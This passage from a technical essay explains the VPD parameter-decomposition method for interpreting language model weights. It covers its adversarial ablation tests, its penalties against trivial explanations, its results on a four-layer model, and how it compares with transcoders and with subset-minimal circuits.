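There are infinitely many combinations, so the test has to sample them. The stochastic method draws each r at random. VPD does this too, but also uses gradient ascent to search for the values of r that do the most damage.

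To see why random masks aren't enough, suppose that 100 subcomponents have an importance of 0. Half of them each add 0.1 to the score of some word, and the other half each subtract 0.1, so together they contribute nothing. With random masks, their total is typically about 0.3 away from zero. An adversary can keep the 50 that add and remove the 50 that subtract, which raises the score by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when they trained without an adversary, a later adversarial search could make the output worse than random. (Redwood Research had earlier proposed a similar adversary for causal scrubbing.)

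Bushnaq and colleagues say that a decomposition trained with g itself as the mask, which would be a simpler test, could easily get an almost perfect score without capturing any more of the model's computation. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) still uses this test in training, alongside random masks, because it gives a less noisy signal.

The number of subcomponents also leaves out the complexity of the second network. Going by the dimensions in the VPD paper, this network has about 540 million parameters, compared with about 28 million in the weights it helps to explain. An explanation that lists the important subcomponents on each input relies on this much larger, unexplained network to choose them.

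### What rules out each trivial explanation

VPD's training loss adds up several terms, and each trivial explanation does well on some of them.

| Trivial explanation | What makes it attractive | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Every subcomponent is important on every input | All masks equal 1, so the output never changes | A penalty on importance |
| No subcomponent is ever important | The penalty on importance is zero | The masks can remove everything, which ruins the output |
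| The model is one big component | There is only one component to cite | Subcomponents must have rank one, and frequent use incurs a further penalty |
| Each input has its own component | Only one component is important at a time | The masks can switch on other inputs' components, which interfere |
| All the weights are in an unexplained remainder | The sum still equals the network's weights | The remainder always has an importance of 0, so the masks can remove it |

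The first row is the whole-model explanation. Adversarial ablation cannot harm it, so only the penalty on importance counts against it. The user sets that penalty, as in the automated circuit searches.

The model in the paper's experiment has 24 weight matrices of rank 768, so writing them out in full takes 18,432 rank-one pieces. By a rough calculation from the paper's settings, marking all of these pieces as important everywhere would give a total loss of about 31. The trained decomposition had a lower loss, 24.6, of which 24.0 came from a penalty on the size of the remainder. The whole-model explanation would have the lower loss if the penalties on importance and frequent use were a quarter lower and the trained decomposition stayed the same. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the penalty on importance as one of the most sensitive settings. If it is too high, the decomposition reproduces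 the model badly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once.

The explanation with a component for each input is a lookup table. Anyone could build one without examining the network by making up, for each input, a small set of weights that gives the right output, then putting the difference between their sum and the real weights into one more component. Ablating all the unimportant components together would never show that the components were made up. But if ten of them each add 3 to the same word's score, switching on all ten adds 30, while the network adds only 3.

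VPD's remainder resembles the error nodes in sparse feature circuits, but the model must work without it.

### Mechanisms merged into one piece

The rank-one limit doesn't guarantee that a subcomponent is simple. Two unrelated mechanisms that respond to the same direction or write to the same direction can sum to a rank-one matrix. In a theoretical construction that Bushnaq and colleagues discuss, 64 circuits fall into eight groups, and the circuits in each group can merge into a single rank-one matrix. They also saw signs of merging in practice. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming signal was strongly positive or strongly negative.

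The penalty on importance gives no reason to separate such mechanisms. A merged subcomponent that matters at 1,000 positions costs the same as two that matter at 500 each. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than frequency. For a subcomponent that is fully important at n positions in a batch of text, it is proportional to

n × log₂(1 + n)

This gives about 9,970 for the merged subcomponent and 8,970 for the two separate ones, so the formula favors separating them. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the formula by description length, since subcomponents that the model uses more often have to be specified more precisely. They concede that it fixes only one way in which rank fails to measure simplicity, and that they have no general measure of simplicity. They also note that a short description of the weights used on an input isn't necessarily a short description of the computation.

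The penalty can't separate mechanisms that the network always uses together. One of the researchers said in a post, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, that the method would have trouble with several circuits in the same layer if they were all active at every position of every text.

Grouping subcomponents into larger components brings back the trivial explanation with one component. VPD's grouping method minimises

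(sum over groups) uses × (log₂ k + α × rank)

where k is the number of groups and α is the price of complexity. With α = 0, the best solution is to merge everything, because identifying the only group takes log₂ 1 = 0 bits. This is the same mistake as charging for the names of parts but not for their contents. Bushnaq and colleagues used a positive α but didn't tune it carefully, and they mostly studied the subcomponents without grouping them.

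### Decomposing a four-layer language model

The model in the experiment has four layers and 67 million parameters, including the tables that convert tokens to and from vectors, which VPD did not decompose. Bushnaq and colleagues started VPD with 38,912 subcomponents. By the end of training, about 10,000 were alive, meaning their average importance was above a tiny threshold. On average, 205 had an importance above zero at each token position, about 2% of those alive.

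The table shows how well the subcomponents predict the next token without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 kept | 2.94 | 11.8% |
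| g used as the mask | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 kept | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The fourth row is closest to an ordinary test of sufficiency. The original model reached 2.94 after less than an eighth of its training, so the rise from 2.71 to 2.94 is more significant than it looks. The 205 subcomponents therefore leave out much of what the model learned later.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders, which are networks that imitate MLP layers. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the loss rose. It rose less with VPD for a given number of active parts, under all three ways they counted the parts. But the comparison was uneven, because they trained VPD to reproduce the model's output and the transcoders to reproduce the activity of individual layers.

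When they also trained the transcoders on the model's output, VPD lost its overall lead. The best transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. These transcoders were trained on clean inputs from the original model. Transcoders trained this way raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when their inputs included the errors of earlier transcoders. Those trained on inputs with errors also did badly on clean ones, apparently because they had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes. The increase for VPD stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 throughout. This stability is better evidence than the first comparison that VPD captures what the layers do.

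The number of subcomponents in regular use also barely depended on how many were available. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in four runs with between half and four times the usual number, whereas the transcoders used nearly all their features, however many they had.

The decomposition isn't unique, though. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart, the average similarity was 0.28 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. They doubt that a network must have a single correct decomposition and consider agreement between seeds less important than faithfulness to the mechanism.

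VPD did less well in an independent test on a larger model. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one matrix in Gemma-2-2B. They then gave a language model four texts that activated a subcomponent and one that didn't, and asked it to identify the one that didn't. It succeeded 20% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 62% for the researchers' own method. On the four-layer model, VPD's subcomponents had scored about as well as ordinary transcoders once Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1.

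This raises serious doubts about whether VPD works at scale, but the test doesn't measure how faithful the components are. Cao and colleagues train their components to reproduce a matrix's output on the model's own activations. They left out VPD's ablation losses, which had mixed or negative effects in their experiments but are VPD's main safeguard against components made to fit particular inputs.

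Another obstacle is the amount of computation VPD requires. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce it by decomposing only what matters for chosen inputs and using one large component for everything else. For code in CSS, the language that styles web pages, they extracted the relevant part of a four-layer transformer with about 7% of the computation used for its full decomposition. The large component is harmless as long as the model doesn't need it for the chosen inputs; otherwise, much of the explanation would again be one big component.

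### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the finished decomposition with adversaries that took different numbers of optimisation steps:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. With 160 steps, the adversary can push the divergence far above that by ablating only what the method labels unimportant, so the third requirement, taken literally, is not met.

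The researchers want more robustness but argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In theory, a network can contain more circuits than neurons if it uses only a few at a time. The idle circuits still produce slight interference, which mostly cancels out, like the 100 subcomponents that add or subtract 0.1. An unrestricted adversary could remove all the interference of one sign and leave the rest. For the decomposition to withstand this, nearly every circuit would have to count as important on every input, which is close to the whole-model explanation.

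In the evaluation, they therefore require the adversary to choose one value of r for each subcomponent and use it across a whole batch of texts. Interference varies from text to text, so a choice that exploits it in one text should do little in another, while a flaw in the decomposition should cause damage in many texts. The restriction also suits practical uses such as deleting a model's knowledge of biology, where a developer would apply a single edit and want the model to behave normally on everything else.

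This is a good reason to restrict the adversary, but it doesn't explain the figures in the table, because the adversary was already under this restriction. With 128 sequences in the batch, it still found masks that severely damaged the output, which suggests real flaws in the decomposition. This could be tested by applying the masks found on one batch to new texts. If the damage persisted, interference in particular texts couldn't be the cause.

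Weakening the adversary doesn't help the whole-model explanation, because its divergence would be zero after any number of steps. A lookup table would still fail, because switching on all its components does damage on almost every input. But a weaker adversary can miss rarer combinations of ablations, and someone has to choose the number of steps, which is another threshold. A developer who reported only the result for 20 steps would give a very different impression from one who reported 320. An auditor should set the adversary's restrictions in advance and ask for results at several strengths.

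Bushnaq and colleagues suggest asking which ablations people are likely to perform in practice, and on which inputs. They accept that idle circuits are slightly involved in the output, and that leaving them out makes the description much shorter but only mostly faithful.

### Parts that cancel each other out

VPD and subset-minimality give different results for parts whose effects cancel each other. Subset-minimality excludes a cancelling pair, because removing both parts together leaves the output unchanged. Under VPD, both parts are important, because removing only one changes the output.

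Hadad and colleagues' XOR network illustrates the difference. The network outputs x2. Part v1 copies x2, v2 and v3 both copy x1, v4 and v5 both compute the XOR of x1 and x2, and v6 is always 0. If we apply VPD's third requirement to these parts, with each one either kept or removed, a part is important on an input when it outputs 1, because removing it would flip the network's answer.

| x1 | x2 | Important parts |
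|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 0 | 1 | v1, v4, v5 |
| 1 | 0 | v2, v3, v4, v5 |
| 1 | 1 | v1, v2, v3 |

Both criteria exclude v6, which is idle. But v1 alone is a subset-minimal circuit for all four inputs, whereas under VPD's requirement, each of the first five parts is important on at least one input.

Under the stricter requirement, explanations of different inputs can be combined. The union of the important parts for the second and fourth inputs is v1 to v5, which gives the right answer on both. Subset-minimal circuits can't always be combined. For example, the circuit v1 works, and so does the circuit made of v2 and v4, but their union always outputs 0.

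A search that ignores cancellation can also find circuits that the model doesn't use. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* repeats OpenAI's work on sparse transformers with a nonsensical task, in which sentences about a girl must continue with "when" and sentences about a boy with "is". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes.

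In the discussion below the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested an explanation. When a search can ablate many nodes, it can select important ones so that the effects of removing them cancel out. The researcher recommended letting an adversary restore some of the ablated nodes. This would expose such a circuit, whereas subset-minimality could accept it because that criterion is based only on the circuit's behavior with everything else removed.

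Whether cancelling parts count as important also depends on how researchers group them. If v2 and v3 formed a single component, the adversary could only remove them together, and the component would count as unimportant. VPD tests its subcomponents separately and groups them afterwards. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this may be stricter than necessary.

Like subset-minimality, VPD doesn't require an explanation to include backups. In the model with two identical chains, it can classify one chain as important and the other as unimportant.

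Subset-minimality suits someone who wants a smaller network that does the same job, or a short account of how the answer could be computed. Including a thousand cancelling pairs would only make the network larger or the account longer. VPD's requirement is better for editing a model. Bushnaq and colleagues changed how their model predicts emoticons by altering a single subcomponent, and an editor who does this needs to know which other parts are safe to change. Anyone who deleted v2 because it was missing from the smallest circuit would get wrong answers whenever x1 was 1. VPD's requirement is also better for a safety auditor if the developer will keep training the model, because an update could alter one member of a cancelling pair but not the other.
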